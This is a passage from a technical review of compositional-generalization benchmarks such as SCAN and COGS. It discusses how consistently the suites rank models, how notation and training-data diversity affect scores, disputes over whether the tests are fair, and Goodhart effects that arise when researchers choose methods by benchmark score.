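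It did better where data were scarce. In translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala, it raised the plain Transformer's BLEU score by 3.6% to 13.1% in all four directions. The absolute gains were small. The 13.1% gain, for English to Nepali, was from 4.43 to 5.01, and both scores indicate poor translations. The version with a fixed distance limit, which had improved "add jump" about tenfold, did worse than the plain Transformer in every direction.

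Chaabouni and colleagues also built a natural-language counterpart to "add jump". French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it, so "new response" becomes "nouvelle réponse", while "specific response" becomes "réponse spécifique". They assigned one adjective to each of eight nouns, then took a large collection of translated sentences and removed those that used any of these nouns with a different adjective. About 1.5 million sentences were left for training. "Response" could appear with "specific" but not with "new", although "new" appeared with many other nouns. The 659 test sentences used the eight nouns with adjectives that go on the opposite side of the noun from the assigned one.

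The modified network included both the right noun and the right adjective 14% more often than the plain Transformer, again in relative terms. The plain Transformer often dropped the adjective or used a synonym, which avoided the unfamiliar order. For "a good solution", it wrote "solution adéquate" instead of "bonne solution", because it had seen "solution" only with an adjective after it. A synonym can be a good translation, so the measure counts some acceptable answers as failures.

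This is the best evidence so far that work on SCAN can help on other tasks, and it fits the benchmark-driven prediction under certain conditions. But a higher "add jump" score poorly predicted which modifications would help. Chaabouni and colleagues found the useful one by also testing on German translation, and they recommend SCAN only to researchers who guard against overfitting to it in this way. The useful modification also took its distance term from T5, a general-purpose model not designed to solve SCAN, so supporters of general-purpose models could claim some of the credit.

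### How similarly the suites rank models

Moving one method at a time to another suite is slow, and a failure may result more from the move than from the method. Another approach is to run the same models on many suites and compare the rankings. Kaiser Sun, Adina Williams and Dieuwke Hupkes did this in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023).

Sun and colleagues tested six models. Three started from random weights: a Transformer, an LSTM that reads in one direction, and one that reads in both. Two, T5 and BART, were pretrained. The sixth, Neural-BTG, was designed for compositional tasks and combines a neural network with a grammar that divides a sentence into nested phrases. They trained each model several times with different random seeds.

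The tests were 18 splits of four datasets: eight of SCAN, two of COGS, and four each of GeoQuery and Spider. People wrote the questions in the last two. GeoQuery has 880 questions about American geography, and Spider's questions draw on many databases. Four splits were random, one for each dataset, and the other 14 were compositional in some sense. For instance, some tested models on longer examples, while others withheld sentence templates or used a version of the MCD method adapted to human-written data.

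To compare two splits, Sun and colleagues measured their concurrence, the correlation between the scores that the splits give to the same set of models. They took the idea from a study of question-answering benchmarks. If $P_1$ holds the models' scores on split $D_1$ and $P_2$ their scores on split $D_2$, then

$$\mathrm{CONCUR}(D_1, D_2) = \mathrm{corr}(P_1, P_2).$$

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the models. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

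The average concurrence between different splits was 0.22. Some disagreement is unavoidable because scores vary between training runs, so Sun and colleagues also compared each split with itself across runs. That average was 0.76, a rough upper limit for what two different splits could achieve. The earlier study's threshold for high concurrence was 0.8, but because the average for a split compared with itself was below that, they lowered it to 0.7. Only 10 of the 153 pairs exceeded the new threshold.

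Five of those ten pairs included a random split. For example, the models ranked much the same on the random split of GeoQuery as on the template split of Spider, with a concurrence of 0.84. In such cases, a researcher would learn about as much from an ordinary test on one dataset as from a compositional test on another.

### One comparison by hand

The scores on COGS and MCD1, one of SCAN's MCD splits, illustrate low concurrence. These are the mean accuracies that Sun and colleagues report, with each model's rank in brackets.

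| Model | COGS generalization set | SCAN MCD1 |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.9% (1) | 24.6% (1) |
| BART | 78.6% (2) | 0.4% (6) |
| Transformer | 56.1% (3) | 1.1% (5) |
| One-directional LSTM | 21.3% (4) | 5.9% (3) |
| Two-directional LSTM | 14.8% (5) | 12.2% (2) |
| Neural-BTG | 2.8% (6) | 1.8% (4) |

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of models. A pair is concordant if the same model wins on both splits, and discordant if the winner changes. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and $n$ models, and no ties,

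$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Six models make 15 pairs. T5 wins on both splits against each of the other five, which gives five concordant pairs. Both LSTMs beat Neural-BTG on both splits, which adds two more. The other eight pairs are discordant. BART beats the Transformer, both LSTMs and Neural-BTG on COGS but loses to all four on MCD1. The Transformer likewise beats both LSTMs and Neural-BTG on COGS and loses to them on MCD1. Finally, the two LSTMs change places. So

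$$\tau = \frac{7 - 8}{15} \approx -0.07.$$

Knowing how two of these models compare on COGS therefore gives almost no information about how they compare on MCD1. BART is the clearest case, ranking second on one split and last on the other. Sun and colleagues report 0.02 for this pair of splits. Their values include variation between training runs, which a calculation from mean scores leaves out, but both numbers are close to zero.

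In this example, T5 comes first on both splits, and without it the tau would be −0.6. By mean score, T5 comes first on 13 of the 14 compositional splits, which the average of 0.22 doesn't show. The exception is SCAN's length split, where the one-directional LSTM beats it by 15.3% to 14.1%. Someone who only wanted the best of these six models would therefore have chosen the same one on almost any suite. Supporters of general-purpose models can reasonably cite this, although BART is also pretrained and got 0.4% on "add jump", where T5 got 95.0%.

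### Human-written data, rule-generated data and invented words

Sun and colleagues looked for the source of the low values and found that human-written datasets ranked models more consistently than synthetic ones did. The average concurrence was 0.54 between two human-written splits, 0.22 between two synthetic splits, and 0.19 between a human-written split and a synthetic one.

These averages are a problem for a research program that relies on SCAN and COGS. Synthetic splits predicted one another hardly any better than they predicted results on human-written data. This weakens the defense that SCAN and COGS measure the same underlying ability, even if neither predicts results on human-written questions very well. Switching to human-written questions would not solve the problem, because even 0.54 is well below the threshold of 0.7.

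The choice of dataset affected how splits ranked models slightly more than the kind of compositional generalization they were meant to test, such as handling longer sentences or new words. Splits made by different methods from the same dataset had an average concurrence (similarity in how they ranked models) of 0.38, compared with 0.32 for splits made by the same method from different datasets. If splits disagreed mainly because they tested different kinds of generalization, those made by the same method should have ranked models similarly even when the data differed.

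Sun and colleagues checked this with length splits, the only kind they could make for all four datasets. They created the COGS length split themselves. Concurrence between length splits averaged 0.16. It was 0.54 for COGS and GeoQuery and 0.01 for COGS and SCAN.

Reversing a task can change the ranking of models. NACS is SCAN with the inputs and outputs swapped, so the model receives actions and produces the command. BART scored 0.4% on SCAN's "add jump" split and 67.6% on the corresponding split of NACS, while T5 scored about 95% on both.

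Prior exposure to English words could also distort the comparison, so Sun and colleagues repeated the invented-word experiment on COGS and extended it to GeoQuery and SCAN. On SCAN's "turn left" split, T5 fell from first place with 70.3% to fifth with about 20%, and the one-directional LSTM came first. On COGS, the plain Transformer stayed at around 57% but rose from third to first because T5 and BART both fell to 50% or lower. T5 kept its lead on GeoQuery, but its lead on the other two suites depended on familiar words.

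The concurrence between each original split and its altered version ranged from 0.23 to 0.69, so every pair fell below the 0.7 threshold. GeoQuery's highest value was not far below the 0.76 that a split typically reaches with itself, so the change there may be mostly noise. The values on SCAN were 0.29 and 0.23, which reflect a real re-ranking.

Using invented words, which removes one known source of distortion, also brought some of the semantic-parsing datasets slightly closer together. Average concurrence among the altered splits, excluding SCAN, rose from 0.63 to 0.66, and more pairs of splits met the threshold, including several that paired COGS with altered versions of GeoQuery. The change did not bring SCAN into line with these datasets, and with SCAN included, the average fell from 0.49 to 0.41.

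### How much weight the rankings can bear

Six models are few for this kind of comparison. If two splits ranked six models independently, tau would still typically be about 0.35 away from zero by chance, so a single value such as 0.02 or 0.35 means little. The average over 153 pairs is more reliable, but all the pairs use the same six models, and a different six might have given a different average.

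The result also depends on how well each model was trained. Csordás and colleagues got 81% on COGS from a plain Transformer with better settings, compared with 56.1% here. With that score, the Transformer would have overtaken BART, and the tau in the worked example would have changed from −0.07 to +0.07. The plain Transformer also scores 53.3% on "around right" in the table that Furrer and colleagues compiled but 97.6% in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments, a difference larger than the gain from most methods.

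Scoring rules can matter even more. T5 initially scored zero on COGS because its spacing differed slightly from the reference answers. Once Sun and colleagues ignored spacing, it had the highest score.

Neural-BTG was the only specialized architecture tested, and it represented its class poorly. It scored 12.3% on SCAN's random split, so its low scores on the compositional splits reflect trouble learning SCAN at all. Sun and colleagues left out the architectures that do very well on SCAN because they considered them too narrow. The study therefore shows that suites rank ordinary models differently, but not whether the gains of CGPS or LANE would carry over. For CGPS, the evidence is still the experiment by Furrer and colleagues.

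Several splits were also so hard that most models scored close to zero, where small differences can produce a meaningless ranking. On MCD1, only 1.4 points separate Neural-BTG, the Transformer and BART. Such differences can make the rankings on two splits agree as well as disagree. The six models rank in exactly the same order by mean score on SCAN's template split and Spider's random split, one of the ten pairs that met the threshold, but five of the six scored 1.1% or less on the SCAN split.

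Sun and colleagues checked whether the level of the scores explained their results. They compared the average score on each pair of splits with the pair's concurrence and found almost no correlation (0.026). This rules out a simple trend in which harder splits have lower concurrence. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that very low and very high scores both make rankings unreliable, because the two effects would cancel out in the correlation. But they also plotted the values and saw no pattern.

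### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated this measurement on compositional suites. In the closest follow-up, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues studied models' judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. They object that Sun and colleagues did not control for differences in the models' size, quality or in-distribution accuracy. A model that is better at everything will score higher on every test, which can make two tests look related even if they measure different abilities. The 2025 paper also wrongly describes Sun and colleagues' study as being about sentence inference.

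To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues followed single models during fine-tuning. They trained OPT and OLMo2, two families of language models with up to about 30 billion parameters, on at most 128 examples from one dataset, and repeatedly tested them on seven others. One of these was HANS, the test for word-overlap shortcuts. For each out-of-distribution test set $d$ and checkpoint $t$, they used the in-distribution score to predict the out-of-distribution score and kept the difference:

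$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t^{\mathrm{ind}})$$

A positive $e_t^d$ means the model did better on $d$ than expected from its in-distribution score. The researchers then correlated these differences between test sets. If performance on all seven test sets depended on a single ability to generalize, a model that did better than expected on one should also do so on the others.

The results showed no consistent pattern. Scores on two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not give more consistent results. The raw scores looked more regular, since the largest models tended to score highest on most of the test sets, much as T5 did in the earlier study. But even a strong model could fail on a particular test. For example, the largest OPT model, fine-tuned on one dataset, scored 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, where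 guessing gives 50%.

This supports the earlier finding on a different task and with larger models. It compares checkpoints of one model, whereas Sun and colleagues compared different models, so it is not a replication. Some of the differences between checkpoints may also be random, which would weaken any correlation. OPT's scores in particular went up and down unpredictably during training.

Researchers now often test new methods on several suites. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* uses four, on the grounds that they capture complementary aspects of compositionality. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports on ten sub-tasks from four datasets. This is better than testing on SCAN alone, but less demanding than the number of suites suggests. Two of the four datasets in the 2025 paper are versions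 of COGS with different output formats. The reinforcement-learning method can reward a model for getting parts of an answer right, and what counts as a part depends on each suite's output format. Good results on all four of the suites used to test that method would show that researchers can adapt it to each one, but a developer with a new task would have to adapt it again.

Moisio and colleagues question whether failures carry over between suites. Most of the evidence that Transformers can't handle new sentence structures comes from COGS and its variants, so they consider it too early to blame the architecture. In two suites, they added training data with other ways of building the kind of phrase that the test withholds. Accuracy rose from about 2% to 92% on a COGS task, and from at most 3% to between 60 and 90% on variants of SCAN. This way of preparing data carried over between suites,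 but they had to write the additional phrases separately for each one and train new networks on them.

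## What a score on a synthetic suite measures

When new training phrases can raise a network's accuracy from about 2% to 92%, the low score reflects the training data as well as the network. Social scientists would call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers had in mind. They commonly check construct validity before relying on a test, but Sun and colleagues complain in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* that language-processing researchers generally skip this check.

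One way to check a test is to compare its results with those of other tests of the same ability. The synthetic suites do badly on this check because they rank models so differently. Another way is to change something that should be irrelevant and see whether the scores change. If pupils' arithmetic marks rose sharply when a school printed the exam in another font, people would stop treating the old marks as a measure of arithmetic. Researchers have made such changes to SCAN and COGS, though they don't always agree on what counts as irrelevant.

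### Solving SCAN almost word by word

The year after SCAN appeared, *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) argued that a network can do well on SCAN without "composition in any interesting way". Given "jump thrice and turn left twice", the network can move a pointer along the command and write out each phrase in turn, counting the repetitions. It has to reverse the order of the two halves only when they are joined by "after", which appears at most once in a command.

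A network that works this way doesn't need its own last output, so Bastings and colleagues removed the connections that feed it back. They also created NACS, which reverses SCAN so that the network translates actions into commands. Four left turns can come from "turn around left" or from "turn opposite left and turn opposite left", and both answers count as correct. After the first "left", the command is complete if the network wrote "around" but not if it wrote "opposite", so the network needs a memory of its earlier output.

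| Network (with attention) | SCAN, random split | NACS, random split | SCAN, "turn left" | NACS, "turn left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 100.0% | 99.8% | 81.1% | 44.1% |
| The same, without its last output | 100.0% | 61.1% | 92.0% | 18.6% |
| GRU | 100.0% | 99.8% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| The same, without its last output | 100.0% | 51.2% | 90.8% | 16.9% |

Removing the feedback made both networks better on SCAN's "turn left" split and much worse on NACS. The pattern is less clear on "add jump", because every version scored 12.5% or lower. But after Bastings and colleagues added eight composed "jump" commands to the training set, the GRU without feedback scored 99.0% on SCAN, compared with 88.0% for the ordinary GRU, and 3.2% on NACS, compared with 21.9%.

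As on NACS, the ordinary GRU did better at translating between English and French, by a small margin of about two BLEU points in each direction. A researcher who chose between these two networks by their "turn left" scores would therefore have picked the one that translated worse.

NACS is harder than SCAN partly because a network has to remember its own output. A network could fail at that and still combine words well, so NACS isn't simply a better measure of the same ability. The experiment mainly shows that a network can score high on SCAN with a strategy that would fail on most other tasks.

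### How many verbs the network has seen

Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Bastings and colleagues remarked that nothing in the "add jump" training set shows that "jump" is a verb. The main clue is that "walk", "run" and "look" also occur as one-word commands, but three words are a small sample for inferring a rule about a whole class.

In 2021 the usual view was still that ordinary networks couldn't do this. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) described SCAN's "jump" and "around right" splits as solved by specialized approaches but still a challenge for conventional networks. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) trained conventional networks on a version of SCAN with more verbs. The added verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", followed the same rules as "walk", and the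 researchers removed enough of the old examples that the training set didn't grow. "Jump" still appeared once in training, by itself, and the test commands were the original ones.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of verbs until it was nearly perfect. Transformers did about as well as CGPS and the equivariant network, and better than the two-stream network. Patel and colleagues also withheld ten verbs at once, with 100 others in full use, and their best Transformer got 94.5% of 77,060 test commands right. With enough verbs, about 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number, were sufficient for high accuracy.

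As the number of verbs in training grew, the networks' vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs. This would lead the networks to treat "jump" as they treat those verbs. The explanation is plausible, but it leaves open why training on more verbs brings the vectors together.

Another experiment separates learning the rules from applying them to a new word. Patel and colleagues first trained a Transformer on 50 verbs and then trained it further on the original SCAN set. It did very badly on "jump" when they let all its weights change in the second stage, but was almost perfect when they let only the word vectors and the output layer change. The architecture could clearly represent a general rule for "twice" or "around", but further training on SCAN's few verbs could destroy it.

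The same paper offers a reason why COGS looked easier than SCAN in this respect. Besides the words it withholds, COGS has 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 proper names in normal use. When Patel and colleagues removed some of these other words while keeping the training set at 2,500 examples, accuracy on the withheld words fell.

However, extra verbs helped only if the network saw them used. In one test, a tenth of the verbs had 500 composed examples each and most of the others had one, and networks struggled despite the large vocabulary. Word frequencies in real text are also very uneven, so this limit matters outside SCAN. Larger networks also did worse than smaller ones when there were few verbs, although all of them were nearly perfect on a random split. Patel and colleagues concede that the specialized designs have a stronger bias toward the right rule, but they object to the claim that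 ordinary networks have none.

### How COGS writes its answers

COGS tests whether a network can work out what a sentence means, but it can score only the network's written output. Many notations could express the same meaning, and *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts) tested how much the choice of notation affects the score.

Wu and colleagues first made a trivial change to COGS, which writes each variable as three separate symbols. The variable x3, for example, is "x", an underscore and "3", and only the number distinguishes it from other variables. Deleting the other two symbols everywhere raised a Transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on a case where it learns a name in isolation and then has to interpret it as an object. Wu and colleagues suspect that the old notation made the model too likely to guess "x" wrongly. In the training data, "x" followed a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma",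 the most common name, did so 4,279 times.

The notation also affects results on nested sentences. Variables take their numbers from word positions, and the deeply nested test sentences are longer than anything in training. If 47 is the highest number in the training answers, a network has had no training on 48. To separate length from depth, Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables, which added longer sequences but no deeper nesting. LSTMs and Transformers then improved enough on the nested cases to beat the best published results.

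The hardest case moved phrases like "the cake on the plate" from objects to subjects. In the training answers, such phrases never have a low variable number, and their modifier never comes first in the list of statements. The correct test answers need a low number and the modifier first, but the network never put the modifier first. Wu and colleagues tried to break these patterns without giving the answer away. They moved some objects to the front of the sentence ("The box in the tent Emma was sold"), scattered "um" through some sentences, and added participial phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship".

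| Change to COGS training data | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Some objects moved to the front | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| The same, with "um" added | 20.5% | 8.7% |
| Participial phrases with their own label in the answer | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| Participial phrases with the label used for "on the plate" | 82.7% | 88.7% |

If reshuffling the notation without changing its meaning raises a network's score to 20%, then an inability to combine phrases wasn't the only cause of its earlier failures. The notation can't be the only cause either, because 20% is still a poor score.

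The notation can also make the test easier. ReCOGS, the revised suite that came out of this work, replaces the position numbers with random ones and accepts any consistent renaming in the answer. Networks did significantly worse with random numbers than with positions, so they had been relying on word order.

A different simplification, in which some researchers rewrote COGS without variables, went too far. It turns "A zebra needs to walk" into roughly "need(agent=zebra, walk(agent=zebra))", which doesn't show that the zebra that needs something is the same zebra that walks. Drozdov and colleagues used this notation for their prompting experiments, so their 99.2% came from a task that omits part of what COGS requires.

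### From 1.7% to 92.4% with new kinds of noun phrase

Wu and colleagues thought their participial phrases helped by breaking up the old patterns of numbers and positions. Moisio and colleagues (2026) doubted this and tested it. If the network lacked only low variable numbers and early positions, adding participial phrases to subjects alone should be enough. With the phrases in both subjects and objects, and with their own label, accuracy was 32.0%. When they removed the phrases from objects, it fell to 0.2%.

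They propose that the network needs a different kind of evidence. It has to learn that "a cat", "a cat on a mat" and "a cat chasing a mouse" are all noun phrases, and that whatever can fill one noun-phrase position can fill another. If participial phrases occur only in subjects and prepositional phrases only in objects, the two never share a position, so a learner has less evidence that they belong to the same category.

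Their measure, type diversity, is therefore the number of different ways a given kind of phrase is built in the training data. They count these with a formal grammar in which each rule for building phrases is a constructor. "A cat" and "the mice" come from the same constructor, while "a cat on a mat" needs another, so new nouns don't add to the diversity of noun phrases. A single verb also counts as a constructor, of the type verb, so Patel and colleagues had in effect increased the type diversity of verbs.

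COGS is very uneven by this measure. Its word classes have between 20 and about 400 members, but it has only three constructors for noun phrases: simple ones, proper names, and those with a prepositional phrase. The training set includes the last kind only as objects. Moisio and colleagues suggest that this imbalance, rather than anything about Transformers, made new structures look so much harder than new words.

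They tested the idea on the subject case by adding one kind of variety at a time. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 12 training runs. Each row includes everything added in the rows above.

| Added to the training data | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but more sentences of the old kinds | "Mary saw a cat on a mat" | 1.7% (±1.7) |
| Participial phrases in subjects | "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% (±4.3) |
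| Participial phrases in objects | "a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8% (±8.5) |
| Adjectives | "a big dog" | 26.0% (±13.7) |
| Relative clauses | "a small mouse that walked" | 55.4% (±18.2) |
| Plurals | "big dogs" | 69.3% (±12.7) |
| Verb tenses | "will walk" | 73.3% (±10.2) |
| Two artificial structures | "the dog a2 a deck" | 92.4% (±1.9) |

The starting figure comes from a control for the amount of data. Together, the additions lengthen the training set from about 1.7 to 2.7 million words and symbols, and that increase alone might have raised accuracy. Moisio and colleagues therefore enlarged the original set by 60%, using copies of its sentences with different words. Accuracy fell from 2.1% to 1.7%, so size explains none of the rise seen with the additions.

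Verb tenses are also a partial control. They make the sentences more varied without adding new kinds of noun phrase, and as the hypothesis predicts, they brought only a four-point gain, well within the variation between runs. But accuracy was already high when tenses were added, and they might have raised it more if they had been added earlier.

The final rise to 92.4% is weaker evidence for type diversity in general than the earlier rise to around 70% with ordinary English structures. In "the dog a2 a deck", an invented word links two noun phrases just as "on" does. Its label in the answer differs from that of a real preposition, so the network can't just copy the treatment of one to the other. But the structure closely resembles the one withheld from subjects, and the gain of 19 points may owe as much to this resemblance as to the number of constructors. Moisio and colleagues suspect the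 same kind of effect in a 2024 study by Misra and Mahowald, where language models learned a rare phrase type with the help of very similar common ones.

### 120 versions of SCAN

With a grammar as simple as SCAN's, researchers can vary the diversity of words and structures separately. Moisio and colleagues withheld one item at each of three levels: the verb "jump"; "opposite", a pattern for combining a verb with a direction; and an invented instruction that puts three phrases in a new order. The last two each appeared in a single training example.

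They then added alternatives at each level. New verbs were nonsense words. New patterns had names like "avaa", so "walk avaa left" means LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN. Combining five amounts of extra verbs, six of extra patterns and four of extra orderings gave 120 training sets. They kept the sets about the same size, except for the one with no additions, which was smaller, and trained 14 networks on each.

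Accuracy on each withheld item rose with the diversity at its own level. This relationship was similar for the word and the two structures, which is the strongest evidence that structural generalization isn't inherently harder for Transformers than lexical generalization.

Adding variety at other levels sometimes improved generalization and sometimes hurt it. With ten extra verbs, adding 90 patterns raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14%. With 90 extra verbs, adding the same patterns lowered it from 93% to 76%. This is presumably because more constructors in a training set of fixed size leave fewer examples of each.

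### A conflict with compound divergence

These experiments also seem to contradict Keysers and colleagues, who found that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises and suggested that compound divergence captures the core difficulty of compositional generalization. In the SCAN variants, accuracy rose with compound divergence, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 at the three levels.

The formula for divergence shows how this can happen. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a compound that makes up the whole test set and 1% of the training set gives a divergence of about 0.37, as in the earlier example. If new material reduces that compound's share of the training set to 0.1%, the divergence becomes

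$$1 - 0.001^{0.1} \approx 0.50.$$

The new material may be exactly what the network needs to infer the general rule, but it moves training and test further apart by this measure, even though the test hasn't changed. Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to serve as a general measure of how hard a split is, because it rises both when the test becomes stranger and when the training set becomes richer.

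This is a good objection to the general claim, but it does not refute the original finding. Keysers and colleagues compared splits that had almost no atom divergence. Adding 90 nonsense verbs to the training set also raises atom divergence, so the new experiments do not match the original conditions. Within CFQ, compound divergence may still predict accuracy as well as it did in 2019.

### The smaller rise on SLOG

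SLOG, a 2023 successor to COGS, focuses on new structures, including questions and relative clauses. Moisio and colleagues raised average accuracy on it from 27.7% to 47.7%. The gain came from both type diversity and changes to the notation, such as splitting "painted" into "paint" and "ed" and listing the parts of the answer in a different order.

The order mattered most for questions like "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?". In the original order, the network has to fill in what the boy returned before the jacket has appeared in the answer. It tended to put the question mark there, and then again in the right place. It used the question mark more than once in 63.2% of its answers with the original order and in 18.1% with the new one.

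More varied noun phrases improved accuracy much more on some structures than on others. Accuracy rose from near zero to around 80% on one kind of nested relative clause, but only from 0.0% to 1.8% on relative clauses in subjects. On prepositional phrases in subjects, which had reached about 70% in COGS, it reached about 35%. Moisio and colleagues attribute most of the average gain to noun-phrase diversity, but the spread suggests that other properties of these sentences also matter a good deal.

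They list other reasons for caution. They tested only Transformers, with one configuration per experiment, and the results varied widely between runs. Accuracy usually levelled off below 100%, so the results don't show that enough variety would make a Transformer as systematic as a person. The number of constructors depends on which grammar a researcher uses. They find it plausible that new words and new structures would be about equally hard for Transformers trained on real text, where noun phrases come in many more forms, but they didn't test this.

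### Whether the test is fair

Some researchers raise a different objection to the subject case. A learner that has seen "the cake on the plate" only as an object could reasonably conclude that such phrases occur only as objects. Wu and colleagues point out that languages often treat subjects and objects differently, and that learners presumably discover this partly from what they never hear. If so, a score of 0% might reflect a sensible inference from the training data.

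Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a standard for such disputes in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. As Moisio and colleagues explain it, a training set is fair if it gives a very simple learner everything it needs to handle the test. This learner records the inputs each step of interpretation has received and the resulting outputs. By this standard, it is fair for COGS to test "hedgehog" as an object, because all simple nouns have the same form in the answer and the learner has seen others as objects, but unfair to test "the cake on the plate" as a subject, because no phrases of that form appear as subjects in training. The other two structural cases in COGS are also unfair.

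Jabbar and colleagues took this further in 2025 and called the subject case ill-posed. They made a lexical case harder by removing the similarities between a test word and others of its class, and made the structural case easy by adding some examples of the withheld structure to the training set. They also pointed to the success of pretrained models. Moisio and colleagues reply that this evidence shows the case is hard, but not that it has no right answer. They also say Geiger and colleagues leave unclear whether the standard is necessary or sufficient for fairness. If it is necessary, no fair test could require a network to generalize to a new structure.

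They mainly argue that people manage such cases. Their example is a sentence with a subject of more than thirty words, about a hedgehog that ate almost a whole cake and went to sleep in her burrow. Readers understand it even though none of them has met that exact structure as a subject before. They also cite research by Kim and Smolensky on adults learning an artificial language.

The hedgehog sentence is an easier test than the one in COGS, though. English readers have seen thousands of subjects with clauses and prepositional phrases attached, so only this arrangement is new to them, whereas the network's training data contains no subjects with anything attached. If Moisio and colleagues are right about type diversity, readers do well partly because they have encountered a variety in English that COGS lacks.

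The two sides also use different standards. Geiger and colleagues ask whether the data support the answer without relying on the learner's preferences, while Moisio and colleagues ask whether a learner with human-like preferences would get the answer right. More than one rule fits any finite training set, so Geiger's stricter standard can't apply to every interesting case. Moisio's looser standard requires knowing what people would do with the same training data, which is hard to test cleanly in adults because they already speak a language.

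### What a low score leaves open

A score of 0% on the subject case shows that this network, given these examples in this notation, didn't prefer the rule the researchers wanted. If another network succeeds under the same conditions, its bias is better suited to those conditions, which should interest anyone who wants machines to learn from sparse evidence.

A low score doesn't show that the architecture can't use the rule. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) presents a hand-written program for this task in a language meant to express only what a Transformer can compute. For prepositional phrases in subjects, the program ignores the preposition and the noun after it when working out which variable to use. This shows that a Transformer could represent the rule, though training might not find it, and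 a low score is consistent with either a limit of the architecture or a failure of training.

The failure is not limited to Transformers. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes a system based on a formal grammar that solved every case in COGS except this one, where it scored 0% in a single run. The paper traces the failure to an operation that never occurs in training: attaching a modified noun phrase on the subject's side of the verb. Because such different systems fail on the same sentences, the training data are a more likely cause than the architecture.

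When a method is designed to raise a low score, some of the gain may come from fitting the suite's peculiarities. CGPS, for example, did worse when it received its own last output, which a translation network normally needs. Even a method with a real bias toward the right rule may mostly be making up for a shortage of verbs, which English doesn't have because it has thousands. Ordinary Transformers matched CGPS once they had enough verbs.

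Such a bias could still be useful where variety is unavailable. Some kinds of phrase have only one or two constructors in a language's grammar, so more text would not supply others, and many real words are as rare as those on which Patel and colleagues' networks struggled. To find out which situation a method suits, a researcher could train it and an ordinary network on versions of a suite with few and with many constructors. If the method's lead disappears as the number of constructors grows, more varied data would have worked as well.

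## How choosing methods by score produces Goodhart effects

Even when a benchmark measures something real, its results can mislead people about the top-scoring method. A better ability to combine familiar parts raises scores on SCAN or COGS, but so do other factors. Researchers who keep the highest-scoring method also select for those factors. This produces a Goodhart effect, in which using a measure to select or optimize weakens the link between the measure and its goal.

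Goodhart effects are named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in a 1975 work on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern will usually break down once policymakers rely on it "for control purposes". Most people know a later, broader version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about the auditing of British universities.

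Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy can come apart from the goal it stands for. Garrabrant had introduced them at the end of 2017 in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with examples from basketball:

- In the regressional variant, the proxy reflects the goal plus something else, and selection picks up both. Height goes with basketball ability, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, whose height Garrabrant gives as 6′3″.
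- In the extremal variant, selection reaches cases so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. The tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the goal. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but practising basketball makes nobody taller.
- In the adversarial variant, people with goals of their own manipulate the proxy. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

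Garrabrant considers the adversarial variant the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. A reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. The first objection is fair as history, but the regressional variant matters most for choosing methods because it can occur without bad intentions or mistakes.

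### The variants on a synthetic suite

Picking the best of several finished methods by score produces an effect that closely matches the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. However, Manheim and Garrabrant model the gap between proxy and goal as random noise, while much of the gap between a SCAN score and general ability is stable. For example, the scores of CGPS on "add jump" hardly varied between runs. Repeating an experiment therefore removes the luck of a random starting state but not the method's fit to SCAN.

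Pushing a score towards 100% may produce the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. SCAN scores may indicate something different about designs built to reach 99% than about ordinary networks. CGPS beat an LSTM by almost 99 points on "add jump" and then lost to it on CFQ. This is a weak example of the extremal variant, though, because Sun and colleagues found little agreement between benchmark suites even among mostly ordinary models, so there may have been no relationship to break. For this variant, Garrabrant advises settling for a high proxy value short of the extreme. A researcher could do this by treating 95% on "add jump" as a pass mark and choosing among the methods that pass on other grounds.

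Causal Goodhart effects can arise when researchers redesign a method to raise its score, but not when they choose among finished methods, because, as Garrabrant notes, the choice doesn't change how well an algorithm performs. For example, Bastings and colleagues stopped a GRU from receiving its own last output. This change exploited a peculiarity of SCAN, so the GRU did much better on the "turn left" split but much worse on the reversed task.

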